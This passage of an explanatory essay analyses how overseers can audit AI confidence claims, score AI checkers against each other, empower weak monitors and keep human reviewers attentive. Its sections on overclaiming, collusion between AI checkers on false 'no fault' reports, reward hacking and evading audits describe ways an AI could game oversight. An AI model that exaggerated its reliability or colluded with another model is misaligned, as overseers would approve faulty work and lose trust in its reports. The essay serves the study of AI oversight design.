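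Knowing how many items are easy would help a lot. In another of their schemes, the teacher knows exactly how many students belong at each level and audits only the highest level claimed by more students than belong there. Honest reporting by everyone is then the only equilibrium, so no audits take place. Similarly, an overseer who knew that 800 items were easy could audit every 98% claim if the AI made more than 800 of them. But the proof assumes that students act separately, and a single AI making all the reports could keep to 800 such claims while still making some of them about the wrong items.

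### One wrong verdict proves little

An honest AI that states 80% confidence is wrong one time in five. If its true accuracy at that confidence level were 70%, a wrong verdict would be only 1.5 times as likely. The overseer therefore has to count errors over many audits. To detect a shortfall of Δ from a claimed accuracy p, the number of audits needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/Δ².

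The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shortfall.

| Claimed accuracy | True accuracy | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | About 125 |
| 80% | 75% | About 500 |
| 80% | 78% | About 3,100 |

A more exact formula, which accounts for results varying more at 70% accuracy than at 80%, gives 137 for the first row. Lovén and colleagues show that detecting exaggeration takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations, unless the reports are close to 0% or 100%.

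An overseer who audits 40 items in each batch of 1,000 would need about three batches to detect the 10-point shortfall and 78 to detect the 2-point one. The smaller shortfall also does less damage. When an error causes a loss of 100, accepting a verdict that is 2 points less reliable than claimed adds an average loss of 2. If an error caused a loss of 10,000, the added loss would average 200, and slow detection would matter much more.

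The crudest kind of overclaiming is easier to detect. Suppose the AI states 98% confidence on all 1,000 items but is right on 90.4%. The overseer could audit 60 random items and treat four or more errors as a sign of overclaiming. This test would have an 84% chance of catching the AI and a 3% chance of wrongly accusing one that really is 98% accurate. The audits would cost only 300.

All these figures assume that auditors make no mistakes. If the auditor is right 85% of the time on true-or-false items, the 10-point shortfall would appear as a 7-point drop in how often the auditor agreed with the AI. Detecting it would take about 330 audits instead of 125.

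An AI that always stated its average accuracy would usually pass such a test too. To find out whether the reports can guide routing, the overseer has to compare error rates between items with high and low stated confidence.

### Scoring only the audited items

A developer can penalize the AI without first deciding whether it has overclaimed. If the developer divides the Brier penalty on each audited item by the probability of auditing that item, as in Chen and colleagues' solution, honest reporting remains the best strategy for the AI. The audit probability can vary with the AI's report, provided the developer knows the probability and it is never zero.

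However, the penalties vary much more than they would if the developer scored every item. If X is the ordinary penalty and q the audit probability, the variance rises from E[X²] − E[X]² to

E[X²]/q − E[X]².

When the AI honestly reports 60% on a hard item, auditing a random 5% of items instead of all of them raises the standard deviation of the penalty from about 0.10 to 1.13. Claiming 80% instead would raise the expected penalty by only 0.04. To measure the average penalty with a standard error of 0.02, the developer would need 24 items if it scored them all. If it audited 5% at random, it would need about 3,200 items, including 160 audits.

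Most of this extra noise comes from chance variation in the number of audits. If the developer instead audited exactly one item in twenty, still chosen at random, 24 audits from 480 similar items would give the same precision. Each item would still have the same chance of being audited, so the incentive to be honest would not change.

The full version of *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* shows that a simpler approach, scoring the audited items without the extra weight and taking the AI's word for the rest, rewards exaggeration. If the AI exaggerates by 10 points and the overseer audits 5% of items, the AI gains 0.10 on each unaudited item and loses 0.01 on each audited one. The paper proves that, with this kind of scoring rule, the approach makes honesty the best choice only if the overseer audits every item, even if audit rates can vary with the report.

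### Auditing where the results are hardest to predict

Audits can also help the overseer learn how reliable the AI is on different kinds of work. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) consider a company that uses AI to estimate an average for each of many tasks, such as the share of customers unhappy with a service. The company can buy a limited number of human answers to correct these estimates.

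For each task, let A be the variation in the human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. If the task has importance w and each human answer costs c, the best number of answers to buy is proportional to

√(wA/c).

A task with four times as much unexplained variation should therefore get twice as many human answers. Each further answer on a task helps less, because the n-th answer reduces the weighted error by about wA/n². The best division makes the benefit per unit of cost equal across tasks, so the number of answers grows with the square root of the variation.

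An overseer could use the same rule to estimate the AI's accuracy on several categories of item. If p is the AI's accuracy in a category, the standard deviation of whether a verdict is right is √(p(1 − p)), so a category where the AI is 60% reliable should get 3.5 times as many audits as an equally important one where it is 98% reliable. With 100 audits, the split is 78 and 22, while an equal split would need 131 audits for the same overall precision. The rule assigns more audits to categories where the AI's results are unpredictable, which are not always those where it does worst. If the AI were wrong on every item in a category, a few audits would be enough to show it.

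The overseer doesn't know these variations in advance, so Ye and colleagues' policy learns them while it collects answers. It starts with a few answers per task, estimates A for each task, and requests the next answer where it seems most useful. It also adds a bonus to the estimates for tasks with few answers. Without the bonus, a task whose first few answers happened to agree could look easy and get too few further answers.

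They tested the policy on a survey with 68 multiple-choice questions and more than 2,000 respondents. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini predicted each person's answers from their profile. The unexplained variation ranged from 0.024 to 0.239 across questions, and on 21 questions the AI predicted the same answer for everybody.

With 2,000 human answers or more, the policy needed 2.5% to 4.5% fewer answers to reach the same accuracy as dividing them equally between questions. With fewer than about 1,650 answers, or 24 per question, dividing them equally was more accurate. The main reason was that on questions with two possible answers, a run of identical early answers led the policy to collect fewer answers while its estimate was still poor.

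The savings were larger, up to 22.7%, in simulations where the tasks differed more. When Ye and colleagues also gave the survey questions different importance and costs, the policy's error was up to 40% lower than with an equal division. An overseer whose categories differ widely in stakes may therefore gain more than the survey result suggests. An overseer with similar categories and few audits should divide the audits equally.

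The policy assumes that the AI doesn't react to it. An AI with a stake in acceptance might exaggerate more in categories where audits had become rare. Dividing each penalty by that category's audit probability would offset this, but it would also make the penalties noisier.

### Peer scoring

Audits require somebody who can find the right answer. Peer scoring avoids this requirement by rewarding an AI for how well its report predicts another AI's report. Bergemann and colleagues give a simple example that can be applied to checking programs. A change to a program is equally likely to be safe or faulty, and two AI checkers examine it separately. Neither finds a fault if the change is safe, and exactly one does if it is faulty. Both checkers prefer the overseer to approve the change, but the overseer should do so only if neither finds a fault.

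An AI that finds no fault should think there is a two-thirds chance that the other AI found none either, while one that finds a fault knows that the other didn't. The overseer can therefore treat each AI's report as a forecast of the other's and score it with a version of the Brier score.

| An AI's report | Score if the other reports no fault | Score if the other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
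| Fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other AI is honest, an AI that found no fault has an expected score of 5/9 for saying so and 1/3 for inventing one. An AI that found a fault scores 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. Honesty scores 2/9 more in both cases, although the overseer never learns whether the change was faulty. If approval is worth 1 to each AI, multiplying the scores by 4.5 is enough to make reporting a fault at least as good as hiding it.

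Bergemann and colleagues prove a much more general result: the designer can get the AIs to follow any rule they are capable of following. The designer gives each AI a reward that cancels its own preferences, and adds an unlimited penalty for departing from the rule. The proof also requires that any two AIs with different knowledge or preferences have different beliefs about their peers, and that the designer know those beliefs. In the program example, the overseer needs to know the two-thirds figure. Finding the equivalent for a pair of language models would be hard without testing them on changes whose faults were already known.

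Some evidence suggests that peer scoring can work without such exact knowledge. Bergemann and colleagues describe experiments by Qiu and colleagues (2026), who had a separate "expert" model estimate how likely one model's answer was, given another's. They used these scores to rank pairs of answers, then trained a model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. This training recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost when the researchers trained it to deceive. Peer scoring also worked better when the models giving the answers were larger relative to the expert, which is encouraging for overseers who must rely on a weaker system.

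### Making biased AIs compete

An overseer can also penalize AIs for how far their actions differ, instead of scoring their reports. In Bergemann and colleagues' next example, two AIs each choose a number, and both know the right one. Suppose it is 0.80, but one AI prefers a number 0.10 too high and the other 0.10 too low. Without a penalty, they choose 0.90 and 0.70. If each receives a penalty of 4.5 times the squared difference between their choices, they choose 0.81 and 0.79. A large enough penalty brings them as close to 0.80 as the overseer wants.

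The overseer needs to know how the two AIs' biases are related, but doesn't need to know either bias. In general, the reward formula uses a known curve that gives one AI's bias as a function of the other's, and the biases must point in opposite directions. If both AIs preferred a number 0.10 too high, they could both choose 0.90 and avoid the penalty. Two AI checkers that both gain from acceptance would have this problem.

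### A weak monitor for a strong AI

A weaker AI that can't do a stronger one's work may still be able to see what the stronger one is aiming for, perhaps by reading its reasoning. Bergemann and colleagues ask how much power the overseer should give such a monitor. A strong AI again chooses a number, and the right number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The strong AI knows the right number, while the monitor, which has its own bias, knows only the strong AI's bias.

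The overseer can let the monitor approve or reject the strong AI. If the monitor rejects it, the number is set at 0.50. A more powerful monitor can set upper or lower limits on the strong AI's choice, and the most powerful can choose the strong AI's rewards. The table gives the human's expected squared error when the monitor prefers a number 0.10 too high.

| Monitor's power | Strong AI has no bias | Strong AI has a bias of 0.30 |
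|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.090 |
| Set limits | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets rewards can remove the strong AI's bias, but it introduces its own bias instead. If the strong AI has a 5% chance of being biased, the overseer does best to let the monitor only approve or reject. Letting the monitor set limits is best when that chance is between about 9% and 12%, and letting it set rewards is best above that.

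Current safety methods resemble some of these arrangements. In one, a trusted model either approves an untrusted model's output or rejects it and uses a safer substitute. Bergemann and colleagues also cite work by Kenton and colleagues (2026), in which one model criticizes another's actions before an AI judge assigns the training reward. This reduced reward hacking, where a model earns rewards without doing the task as intended.

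In theory, the overseer can get exactly the right number even if the monitor is biased. The monitor reports the strong AI's bias, and the overseer applies rewards that cancel a bias of that size. If the report is wrong, these rewards make two extreme numbers, far outside the range from 0 to 1, attractive to the strong AI. A monitor that misreports the bias therefore risks an outcome it would dislike much more than the right number. The overseer needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's own bias. If the limit is 0.10, the higher extreme must be above about 1.56.

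This depends on the monitor reading the strong AI's bias perfectly. If the higher extreme is 1.6 and the monitor honestly reports a reading that is off by 0.05, the strong AI would choose an extreme number 5% of the time, and the human's expected loss would be about 0.022. The average loss would be lower, about 0.0125, if a monitor with a bias of 0.10 set the rewards itself and its readings were equally likely to be 0.05 too high or too low. There may also be no suitable extreme in checking work, since an AI cannot decide 160% of the items.

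### Shared mistakes and collusion

Peer scoring rewards an AI for predicting what another AI will report, so two AIs that have learned the same falsehood can both score well by repeating it. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's mistakes coincided with Gemini's more than a model's mistakes coincided with people's. Suppose two AI checkers are each right on 60% of hard true-or-false items. If their mistakes are unrelated, a verdict they agree on is right 69% of the time. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.6, it is right only 62% of the time, which is barely better than one checker alone.

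Using models from different developers or giving them different sources to search may reduce this overlap. An overseer can measure the remaining overlap by auditing some items on which the AIs agree, since auditing only their disagreements would miss every shared mistake.

AIs can also coordinate on false reports. In the program example, if both always report no fault, each scores 7/9, more than the 2/3 they would average by reporting honestly. The overseer then approves every faulty change. Either AI could do better by reporting a fault while the other reported none, so two AIs acting independently would not keep doing this. Two copies of one model might, because training that changes one copy's behaviour also changes the other's.

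Even independent AIs could settle on useless reports. If one always reports no fault and the other always reports a fault, neither gains by changing, and the overseer rejects everything. Bergemann and colleagues show that honesty is an equilibrium but leave ruling out other equilibria to future work. A monitor has a similar weakness. If it has the same bias as the strong AI, the human's loss is the same whether the monitor can approve, set limits or choose rewards.

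A few audits can make collusion unprofitable. Colluding on "no fault" gains each AI 7/9 − 2/3 = 1/9 per change, and half of the changes are faulty. If the overseer audits 5% of the changes on which both AIs report no fault, the deterrence condition is

0.05 × 0.5 × F ≥ 1/9,

so a penalty of about 4.4 for each AI is enough. Honest AIs would never pay it, because in this example one of them always finds the fault. If both could honestly miss a fault, the overseer would again have to count errors over many audits to tell collusion from bad luck.

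## Keeping human checkers attentive when the AI is usually right

So far, the human checker in the running example has been right 85% of the time under every arrangement. But that accuracy takes effort, and the overseer usually sees only the checker's verdicts. A checker who can see the AI's verdict can approve it without checking. If checkers did this on the 200 hard items, they would collect 1,000 in fees and correct nothing. The total cost would be 10,600, or 1,000 more than leaving everything to the AI.

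The overseer could pay a bonus for each correct final verdict. Suppose careful checking costs the person k per item, the AI is wrong with probability e, and care raises the chance of catching an error by d. Care changes the final verdict only when the AI is wrong and the person catches it, so it raises the chance of earning the bonus B by e × d. Careful checking is worth the person's while when

B ≥ k/(e × d).

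Suppose careful checking costs a person k = 1 per item and catches an AI error with probability d = 0.5. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus for a correct final verdict must be at least 20 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and at least 200 if it is wrong 1% of the time. The overseer pays this bonus on nearly every item, because nearly every final verdict is right whether or not anyone checked. At a 1% error rate, a careful checker's final verdicts are right 99.5% of the time, so the overseer pays an average of 199 per item for effort that costs the person 1.

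Routing the hard items to people makes it easier to keep them attentive. In the running example, the AI is wrong on 40% of the hard items, so a bonus of 5 is enough. The bonus would have to be about 21 if people checked a random mix of items, and 100 if they checked only easy ones.

Hiding the AI's verdict can also help keep checkers attentive. On a true-or-false item, a person who guesses is right half the time and a careful one is right 85% of the time, so a bonus of 1/0.35, or about 2.9, is enough to make careful checking worthwhile, however good the AI is. Hiding the verdict stops working when one answer is nearly always right. If 98% of changes to a program are harmless, a person can approve them all unread and be right 98% of the time.

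### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human–AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of their research for managers, lists three ways a rational organisation might respond, even when a person and an AI working together would give the best results. The organisation might delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept some failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

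The bonus formula shows how the last of these can make sense, even though it sounds perverse. Suppose an error costs 10,000, careful checking still costs the person 1, and a careful person catches 90% of the AI's errors.

| AI's error rate | Bonus needed | Cost per item with a careful checker | Cost per item with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37 | 67 | 300 |
| 1.5% | 74 | 89 | 150 |
| 0.5% | 222 | 227 | 50 |

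Halving the AI's error rate from 3% to 1.5% saves 15 per item in uncaught errors but adds 37 in bonuses, so the overseer would be better off with the less accurate AI. At an error rate of 0.5%, the overseer's best option is to drop the human checker and accept the errors.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct verdicts, the average pay needed to sustain any level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/e. They also prove a weaker lower bound for all schemes that depend only on whether final verdicts are right, including random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and pay for agreeing with other checkers. Under these schemes, pay for a checker who is indifferent to risk must grow at least as fast as log(1/e).

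That second limit is much less discouraging than the first, since log(1/e) only doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%. The straight-line bonus is expensive because it mostly rewards people for verdicts the AI got right. If the overseer could instead pay 2 per item and fine the person 200 for each wrong final verdict, the incentive would be the same. With a 1% error rate and d = 0.5, the average cost after fines would be only 1 per item. But few people would accept a fine worth a hundred items' pay, and Yin and colleagues assume pay cannot fall below zero.

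An overseer can get close to this without fines by paying only for perfect batches. Suppose the person earns 417 if all 100 final verdicts in a batch are right, and nothing otherwise. A careful person earns the bonus 61% of the time, compared with 37% for someone who approves everything, and that difference is just enough to cover the effort of checking. The average cost is about 2.5 per item instead of 199. As the AI improves, pay has to grow without limit if the batch size is fixed, but the overseer can avoid this by using longer batches.

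The drawback is that careful people get nothing for 39% of their batches. The overseer also has to check whether all 100 verdicts were right, which is the work the human checkers were supposed to do.

### Planting errors

The overseer can avoid that work by planting errors. On a random share ρ of the items, for which it already knows the answer, the overseer replaces the AI's verdict with a wrong one. It pays a bonus b whenever the person corrects a planted error. If people cannot tell which items these are, care raises the chance of earning the bonus by ρ × d, so they will check carefully when

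b ≥ k/(ρ × d).

The formula no longer includes the AI's error rate. With 5% of items planted, the bonus must be 40. A careful person corrects half of the planted errors, so the average bonus per item is 0.05 × 0.5 × 40 = 1, which equals the cost of the effort. The same is true for any planting rate, since ρ × d × k/(ρ × d) = k. A person who catches some errors without trying would earn somewhat more, but the average bonus still wouldn't depend on how often the AI is wrong.

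Yin and colleagues call these "sentinel" items and prove that they sustain effort at a finite cost even when people can vary their effort gradually. Ordinary test questions don't do this, because a person who copies the AI's answer also earns the bonus whenever the AI is right.

Preparing the planted items also costs money, and the overseer must keep the false verdicts out of the real records. Yin and colleagues suggest that an overseer who cannot alter the AI's output could add items the AI is known to get wrong, though this would make the mix of items less representative.

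Careful checking can cost more than it saves, even when its cost is finite. If an error costs 100 and the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a careful person who catches half of the errors saves an average of 0.5 per item, but the effort costs 1 per item. The overseer should then leave the items to the AI. With these figures, careful checking is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than 2% of the time.

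Planted errors might help even without a bonus, because they make errors less rare, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, planting errors on 5% of items raises the share with an error to about 6%. *Flow-by-Flow* also points out that motivation doesn't give people more time. If AI helps developers submit three times as many applications to a review agency, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the agency will still approve 50% more harmful applications.

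The main weakness of planted errors is that they reward people for finding planted errors. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the AI's real mistakes, people will learn to check just enough to find them. Yin and colleagues haven't tested how people respond. In simulations with survey and protein data, their method cost roughly 70–80% less than the alternatives for equally precise estimates, but the simulated workers chose their effort exactly as the theory predicts.

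### When people can choose how much to delegate

Many workers can also ignore the AI and do the task themselves. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses what share of tasks to delegate to an AI and how much effort to put into checking its output. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task. The worker alone makes this effort, but the institution has more at stake in the result.

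In their main example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The institution gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, and it bears 30% of the worker's costs. The table shows the average payoffs for a worker who finds that doing a task costs 1.2 in time and effort.

| Worker's choice | Success rate | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
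|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task | 75% | 3.30 | 7.14 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Delegates, checks and catches a quarter of the AI's errors | 71.5% | 3.30 | 6.38 |

The last row describes a worker whose checking ability makes delegating with checks exactly as attractive as doing the task. A slightly worse checker would do every task alone, while a slightly better one would delegate every task. The switch is sudden because delegation has the same value on each task, so there is no reason to delegate only some of them. (In an extension where delegation becomes more costly the more of it the worker does, the switch is gradual.)

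The switch also lowers the institution's payoff, from 7.14 to 6.38, as the worker's checking ability rises past the threshold. In this example, the institution gains from delegation only if the worker catches more than about 37% of the AI's errors.

A better AI can leave the institution worse off if the worker cannot check its output. When the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks, the worker prefers to do the tasks personally. If the AI improves to 67%, delegating is worth 3.38 to the worker, which is more than doing the tasks personally, so the worker delegates them all. The institution's payoff then drops from 7.14 to 5.42 and does not return to 7.14 until the AI succeeds at about 74% of tasks.

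Huang and colleagues consider having the institution give the worker part of its reward. With the AI at 67%, a bonus of 1 for each success would be just enough to persuade this worker to do the tasks again. The institution would pay an average of 0.75 per task and end up with 6.39, compared with 5.42 from unchecked delegation. The same bonus would be wasted on workers who already did their own tasks, so the best amount varies from worker to worker.

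AI reviewers can make all-or-nothing choices too. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed another model's drafts about companies' financial statements, and could look up any of nine lines to check the figures. The researchers told it how often the drafts were wrong. In 96% of 120 reviews, it looked up either nothing or all nine lines, switching from nothing to all nine between stated error rates of 2% and 5%. In all 20 reviews where it looked up the line that exposed an error, it fixed the error. An overseer who replaces inattentive people with an AI reviewer may find that it also stops checking once errors are rare, though these results don't show how people behave.

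Another remedy that Huang and colleagues analyse is to reward checking directly when the institution can observe it. This shrinks the range of workers for whom AI lowers the institution's payoff. But it only works if the institution can tell useful checking from perfunctory checking.

### Thirty-six people overseeing a coding agent

Keeping checkers attentive is hard, according to an experiment with people overseeing an AI coding agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each. The agent wrote correct code on two tasks, and on two others its code visibly failed the automatic checks. On the remaining two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect, such as mishandling an unusual case. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

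Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Participants' confidence was nearly the same whether they had fixed a defect or missed it. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for missed ones in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect.

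An overseer therefore cannot assume that human checkers will flag their own doubtful verdicts. An AI's stated confidence is imperfect, but it often distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones better than these ratings did.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones. The ratings would probably become less informative if the overseer paid people for them.

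Measuring activity would be no better. People spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed a defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, and 43% when they missed it. They also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of that difference must be time spent fixing the code, so it overstates the extra time they spent looking for errors.

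Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, and overall, participants fixed silent defects no better after a visible failure than before one. If the effect is real, an overseer would have to plant errors often to keep people alert.

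Participants also fixed more silent defects in the second round (51%, up from 28%), after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. The feedback may have helped, but everyone received it, so the improvement could instead be due to practice.

### Incentives, skill or interface?

People may check poorly because they aren't rewarded for effort, because they lack the skill to find errors, or because their interface makes errors hard to find. In the bonus formula, a better interface reduces the cost of checking, k, and greater skill raises the chance of catching an error, d. Either change lowers the bonus the overseer has to pay. For example, an interface that halves k also halves the bonus, but that won't make up for a tenfold drop in the AI's error rate.

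Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. Interviewees described checking less when they were rushed, when little was at stake or when the AI had been doing well. One called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Under the theory, people should check less in roughly these conditions, although other interviewees realised only later that they had not been paying attention.

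Fabrizio Dell'Acqua ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Those with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poorer AI or none, according to Ethan Mollick (quoted in Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). This fits the theory of Athey and colleagues (2020) that people have less reason to look for useful information when an AI often makes the decision (summarised in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, 2026).

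The recruiters might also have thought the AI was better than it was. In Qi and Wang's model (*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026), a better AI improves joint performance if people judge its ability correctly, but can worsen it if they overrate the AI and cut their effort too far. Overrating the AI also makes bonuses less effective. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time but people think it is wrong 2% of the time, the bonus has to be 100 instead of 20, so telling them the true error rate would be much cheaper than raising the bonus.

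The evidence on whether interface design helps human checkers is mixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports studies in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the cost of an error was more obvious. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and found that people located errors faster and felt more confident without becoming meaningfully more accurate. The added speed may be useful to an overseer with few human hours, but people won't catch more errors unless they use the time they save to check more items.

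More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects in the 36-person experiment. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Some participants also saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it, and a bonus wouldn't have taught them to interpret it correctly, even if it might have made them look harder.

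Skill can also decline if people rely on the AI, whatever the overseer pays them. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who learn from handling the AI's failures and lose skill on cases they leave to it. To keep their skill, they must work through at least a share

γ/(φπ + γ)

of the cases themselves, where π is how often the AI fails, φ is how much they learn from a failure and γ is how much skill they lose on a case left to the AI. If one failure teaches them ten times as much as they lose on one such case, they need to work through half of the cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. A planted error might also provide practice, if the person who missed it later learns what was wrong.

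Incentives alone therefore probably don't explain weak checking, but it is hard to tell how much they contribute. Dissanayake and colleagues paid people for their time and didn't test whether a reward for finding defects would help. Huang and colleagues fitted their model to one clinician's readings of 38 X-ray cases. Using an AI reduced the average time by about a third and the number of fully correct readings from 17 to 15. Their model explains this as a rational choice of how much to check, but misplaced trust in the AI could produce the same figures, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of incentives either.

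An overseer could test whether low effort is causing checkers to miss errors by planting errors and randomly varying the bonus between batches. If checkers caught more errors when the bonus was larger, low effort would be at least part of the problem. If they spent longer on each item but caught no more errors, the money would probably be better spent on training or an improved interface.

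## What each arrangement costs

Errors that nobody catches are usually the overseer's largest loss. The overseer also pays for careful checking, human time, audits and extra AI computation, and items are delayed while they wait for a human. A loss that is easier to overlook comes from keeping the AI's reports honest, which may require a routing rule that allows more errors than the best rule for an AI that was sure to be honest.

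### The running example with an imperfect signal

With perfect knowledge of which items are hard, the total cost was 5,600. Suppose instead that the AI has only a rough sense of difficulty and flags 70% of the hard items and 10% of the easy ones. The human then checks 140 hard items and 80 easy ones. Each hard item sent to the human saves 20, but each easy item wastes 18, because the human costs 20 and the AI's verdict would have cost 2. The saving is

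140 × 20 − 80 × 18 = 1,360,

which brings the total down from 9,600 to 8,240. That is about a third of the 4,000 that perfect knowledge would save.

If the AI overstates its reliability on every item, the human checks nothing and the total returns to 9,600. Honest reporting of this signal is therefore worth at most 1,360 to the overseer, or 1.36 per item.

Auditing 5% of the 780 accepted items takes 39 checks and adds 195 in human time, which leaves 1,165 of the saving. Having three people check each audited item, to make the audits more reliable, raises the human time to 585 and leaves 775. The overseer should use single-person audits to test the AI's reports, not to replace its verdicts. The AI is right on 95% of the accepted items, so letting a human who is right 85% of the time overrule it on those 39 would add about 393 in losses from errors.

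The overseer might also accept verdicts in proportion to the AI's stated confidence, so that the AI no longer gains suddenly by exaggerating its confidence past a threshold. With honest reports of 74% on flagged items and 95% on the rest, this rule sends about 58 flagged items and 38 others to the human. The total is 9,823, which is higher than if everything were left to the AI, so in this case the rule loses more than honest reporting gains.

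| Arrangement | Human checks | Wrong verdicts | Total cost | Total if an error costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on everything | 0 | 96 | 9,600 | 96,000 |
| Human on everything | 1,000 | 150 | 20,000 | 155,000 |
| Human on flagged items | 220 | 71.4 | 8,240 | 72,500 |
| The same, with 5% audits | 259 | 71.4 | 8,435 | 72,695 |
| Acceptance in proportion to confidence | 96 | 93.4 | 9,823 | 93,909 |
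| Human approves flagged items unread | 220 | 96 | 10,700 | 97,100 |
| Human on exactly the hard items | 200 | 46 | 5,600 | 47,000 |

### Changing one assumption at a time

If human accuracy on the hard items falls from 85% to 65%, a human check on a hard item costs 5 + 35 = 40, the same as the AI's verdict. Even an overseer who knew exactly which items were hard would then gain nothing by sending them to people, and below 65% sending them would raise the total cost. With the imperfect signal, routing stops lowering the total cost when human accuracy falls to about 75%, because the savings on hard items also have to cover the 80 wasted checks on easy ones. At 65%, sending the flagged items to people would bring the total to 11,040. Human accuracy this low is a realistic worry, since the people in Xu and colleagues' study did worse than the AI on the items where it was least confident.

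Too many false alarms can also make the signal worthless. If the AI still flags 70% of the hard items but flags 20% of the easy ones instead of 10%, the wasted checks cost 2,880, slightly more than the 2,800 the useful ones save.

If errors cost ten times as much, the approval threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.845. The flagged items are still below it and the others still above it, so the human checks the same 220 items. But the saving rises about 17-fold, from 1,360 to 23,500, because the human's fees are now small compared with the cost of the errors avoided. The audits still cost 195, so an overseer can afford many more of them when stakes are high. Checking the flagged items prevents about 25 errors for 1,100 in fees, so it is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 45.

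For routing to save money, people must also properly check at least 45% of the flagged items rather than approve them unread.

### What human and AI checks cost in practice

In the running example the AI is free, which is nearly true for simple work. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling TikTok comments for hate speech cost 8.3 cents per comment when people did it and about 0.1 cents when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) estimates that a human review of a research proposal costs $54.90 in labour. Having an AI rank the proposals by comparing them in pairs would cost less than 1% of the total for human review.

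The real cost of using a human can be higher than the nominal fee. The crowdworkers in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) cost $41 per 100 answers about what "they" referred to. The researchers kept only the answers of workers who met their standards, which raised the cost to $93 per 100 usable answers. If the fee of 5 in the running example rose in the same proportion, checking the flagged items would cost an extra 1,405 and eliminate the saving.

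Extra AI computation can also become expensive, because the overseer needs it on every item, not just the flagged ones. At the price ratio in the hate-speech study, one AI run would cost about 0.065 in the running example. Running the AI fifty times per item, as Jain and colleagues did, would cost about 3,200 for the thousand items. Even if this turned the rough signal into perfect knowledge, it would save only another 2,640. Five runs per item would cost about 320 and might be better value.

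More demanding checks cost more. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source programs, each with a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change went in, and people had found the other half only later. The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first five comments on 71.9% of the changes. Each review cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes.

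Together, it and the human reviewers would have caught all the bugs in the first half and 64.2% of those in the second, or 82.1% overall. The test counted only known bugs, so it doesn't show how many of the AI's other comments were false alarms. Someone would have to read about six comments per change to find out. The AI reviewers did much worse on two large private codebases, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

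The benefit of spending more on the AI depended heavily on how the researchers spent the money. A prompt encouraging further exploration improved detection by up to 5.8% for 10% more money, while using several AI agents improved it by 4.7% for more than five times the cost. *HALLMARK* (2026) similarly found that letting citation-checking AI systems use search tools multiplied their cost by two to five without a proportional gain.

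An overseer who uses an AI to estimate an error rate must also pay people to measure how often the AI is wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that the AI cannot save money, however much human labels cost, if correcting for its mistakes leaves as much uncertainty per human label as having people label the items directly.

### The cost of waiting

Human checks take time as well as money, and waiting times rise steeply as people approach full capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula for items that arrive at random and join a single queue:

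average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v²)/2 × average time per check.

Here, ρ is the share of their time that people spend checking, and v is the standard deviation of the checking time divided by its average.

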